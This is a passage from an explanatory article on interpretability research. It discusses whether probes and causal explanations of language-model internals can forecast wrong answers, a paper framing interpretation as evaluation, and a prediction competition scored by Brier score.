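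That may be very hard to see in a run on the original problem. In the price task, the forecaster inspects comparisons that Llama has to make to answer. But an olympiad problem without a contradiction doesn't require the model to find one, so the step that will fail on the changed version may never happen on the original.

The difficulty probe doesn't identify such a step either. When Ishraq and colleagues pushed Qwen's internal state along the probe's direction, the predicted reasoning length changed but the actual length did not. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a larger push might have had an effect. So far, the probe gives a sign of robustness, like the sign-matching heads in the parenthesis classifiers. Nobody knows what causes this sign, so we should expect failures like the probe's reversal on MATH.

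The team's attempts to choose a method in advance were no more reliable. A measure of a problem's familiarity to the model reached an AUC of 0.867 on published examples but correctly predicted only 4 of the 14 hidden cases. A simpler statistic that had failed the team's preliminary test correctly predicted 10.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

If an explanation can predict wrong answers, people can use it for some of the evaluation they now do with benchmarks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that interpretability should be used this way, because models with the same benchmark score can work in different ways, as the parenthesis classifiers did. The paper acknowledges that most interpretations aren't yet good enough for this. It says they should be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove them wrong; reproducible, meaning that they hold across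 runs and kinds of data; and predictive.

Its main example concerns translation into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a neuron active on these sentences makes the model write the masculine "el". The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers sex from profession, or to men, in which case nothing is wrong. Interventions on the training sentences can't distinguish these two readings, but testing the model on a sentence that states the doctor's sex, or on one about a man in another job, could. Without such a test, an auditor might report a bias that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

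The paper lists three common weaknesses in causal explanations. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same change may have different effects on similar inputs, and more than one feature may seem to control the same behaviour. In one case it cites, researchers found a feature for refusing requests by studying a model's chat data, but the feature no longer worked on ordinary web text.

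Forecasts of correctness can help researchers separate good explanations from bad ones. Huang and colleagues found that the better a variable reproduced the effects their algorithm predicted, the better it tended to forecast right and wrong answers, until the reproduction was almost perfect. Above that level, they could no longer tell candidates apart by intervening, but they could still do so by comparing forecasts. They propose that when two candidates for the same variable are otherwise equally good, researchers should choose the one that forecasts better.

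As with the max networks, success at such forecasts means little until someone compares it with forecasts that ignore the model's internals. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, also part of NeurIPS 2026, may help to provide that comparison. Participants estimate the probability p that an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly, and the organisers score them against recorded answers:

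Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the system was right and 0.64 if it was wrong. Submissions were due to close on 30 November 2026. If past results turn out to predict new answers well, an explanation of a model's mechanism will have to do better still to justify the work of finding it.
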